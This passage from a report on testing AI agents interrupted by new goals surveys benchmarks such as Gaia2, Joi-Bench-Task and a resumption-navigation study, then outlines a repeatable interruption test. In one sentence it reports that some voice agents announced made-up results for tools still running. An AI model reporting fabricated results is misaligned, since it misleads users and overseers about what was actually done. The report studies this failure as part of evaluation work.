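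For the billing repair, the developer could reasonably let only one task change the records at a time, allow switching only between complete batches, and give the flight search to a separate agent, with a limit on payment. The developer could then predict most of what matters without knowing which commands either agent will run.

### Benchmarks that add a goal during a run

Developers can check such a design only by interrupting the agent with new goals, which few benchmarks do. *When Users Change Their Mind* tests agents by altering the request they are already working on, and Zeng and colleagues test them by delivering late results from subagents.

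*ARE* (2025) introduced a platform and a benchmark, Gaia2, in which events change a simulated world while the agent works. The benchmark has 800 scenarios, or 1,120 with added variations. According to *Gaia2* (2026), agents by default get alerts about high-priority events but not about minor background ones. *ARE* presents the events as a test of adapting to changing conditions, which is a different skill from switching to an unrelated task and later returning to the first.

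Gaia2 runs each scenario three times and reports the average, which doesn't measure repeatability. An average of 67% could mean that the agent always passes the same two thirds of the scenarios, or that it passes every scenario two times out of three. A user could learn which tasks to give the agent in the first case, but not in the second.

Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 come closer. *Joi-Bench-Task* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial voice agents on everyday requests such as preparing for a journey. In each of 20 scenarios, a simulated user made five requests, then added a sixth while the agent's tools were still running. The tools took between 5 and 60 seconds to return results, and the agent had to obtain and announce all six results. In the comparison runs, the user made only the first five requests.

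| Agent | Reported everything, no addition | Reported everything after the addition | Reported the added result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90% | 55% | 75% |
| GPT Realtime 1.5 | 85% | 75% | 100% |
| GPT Realtime 2 | 85% | 65% | 95% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 50% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 50% | 100% |

The average share of complete reports fell from 80% to 59%. Some drop was expected, because an agent with six results to report has more chances to miss one than an agent with five. But if each result had the same independent chance of success, the average would have fallen only to about 77%, so the extra result explains only a small part of the drop. The agents usually handled the new request but left out some of the old ones. Grok and Gemini sometimes reported made-up results for tools that were still running.

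He and colleagues saw a similar pattern when the user interrupted a spoken report. The agents were instructed to resume afterwards. They did so 74% of the time when the user had asked for a pause, but only 49% when the user had asked a question, though every agent answered the question.

The added requests were somewhat related to the first five, because each served the same practical purpose. With 20 cases per agent, one case changes a score by five percentage points, so small differences between agents mean little.

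In *Preemptive Instruction Following with Resumption*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) inserted goals that were more clearly separate. Their agents moved through simulated buildings to a series of targets, such as a refrigerator or a book. Partway through, the agents had to complete another series, beginning with a different target, and then resume the first series. The table shows the success rates of the researchers' own method after a single interruption on three sets of tasks with familiar kinds of target.

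| Task set | All targets | First target of the inserted series | First target after returning |
|---|---|---|---|
| SG3D | 26.7% | 22.5% | 31.4% |
| OVON | 51.7% | 49.0% | 49.0% |
| GOAT | 50.0% | 44.9% | 58.2% |

Returning to the old series wasn't consistently harder than the rest of the run. With a second interruption, success on the first target after returning fell from 32.5% to 17.5% on SG3D and from 53.8% to 38.7% on OVON, but rose from 44% to 66% on GOAT.

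These figures don't show how much an interruption lowers the agent's performance, because Liu and colleagues didn't report results for the same runs without interruptions. The test also left out two of the hardest parts of switching tasks. The agent always switched after reaching a target, so it never had to find a safe stopping point, and the software repeated the next instruction when the old series resumed, so the agent didn't have to remember it.

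### Delivering the same goal at different points

A developer can run a more direct test on their own agent by sending the same new goal at several points in the same task. He and colleagues show that precise timing is practical: their simulated user delivered the planned message in the right time window in 699 of 700 conversations. For the billing repair, the test could go like this:

1. Set up copies of the database, inbox and payment service, so that mistakes do no harm.
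2. Run the repair alone 20 times and the flight booking alone 20 times, to find out how often each succeeds without the other.
3. Record one run of the repair, saving the files, the records and the agent's context at several points: before the first change, during a batch, between batches, while waiting for approval, and just before the final answer.
4. Restore each saved point 20 times and send exactly the same message, "Book me a flight to Lisbon on Thursday."
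5. Use a log outside the agent to record whether each task succeeded, whether the agent broke any limit, and how long the flight had to wait.
6. Repeat the test with a goal that does depend on the repair, such as sending the March invoices.

Restoring a saved point is better than starting the repair again, because on a second run the agent might take different steps and be at a different stage when the message arrives. If a command was running at the saved point, the test has to restore the command too, or start it again just before sending the message.

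The separate runs in step 2 provide a baseline. If the repair succeeds 90% of the time and the booking 80%, both should succeed about 72% of the time if neither affects the other. A much lower rate when the message arrives at a particular point suggests that interrupting the agent there does harm. If the 20 runs for a single point give widely different results, the agent's behaviour varies even when the timing stays the same, so the timing may not be the cause.

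Twenty runs can reveal large differences, but they can't establish that an agent is safe. If an agent makes no serious mistake in 20 independent runs from the same point, its true failure rate from that point could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper bound to 1% takes about 300 runs without a serious mistake, so a check outside the model still needs to enforce limits on payments and deletions.

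To measure whether users can predict the agent's behaviour, the developer needs their predictions as well as test runs. Before each message goes out, several users look at what the screen would normally show them and write down what they expect the agent to do with the repair, when it will start on the flight, and whether it will ask first. The developer then calculates the share of correct predictions at each point. If users predict well between batches but badly during one, the product should show them when a batch is in progress.
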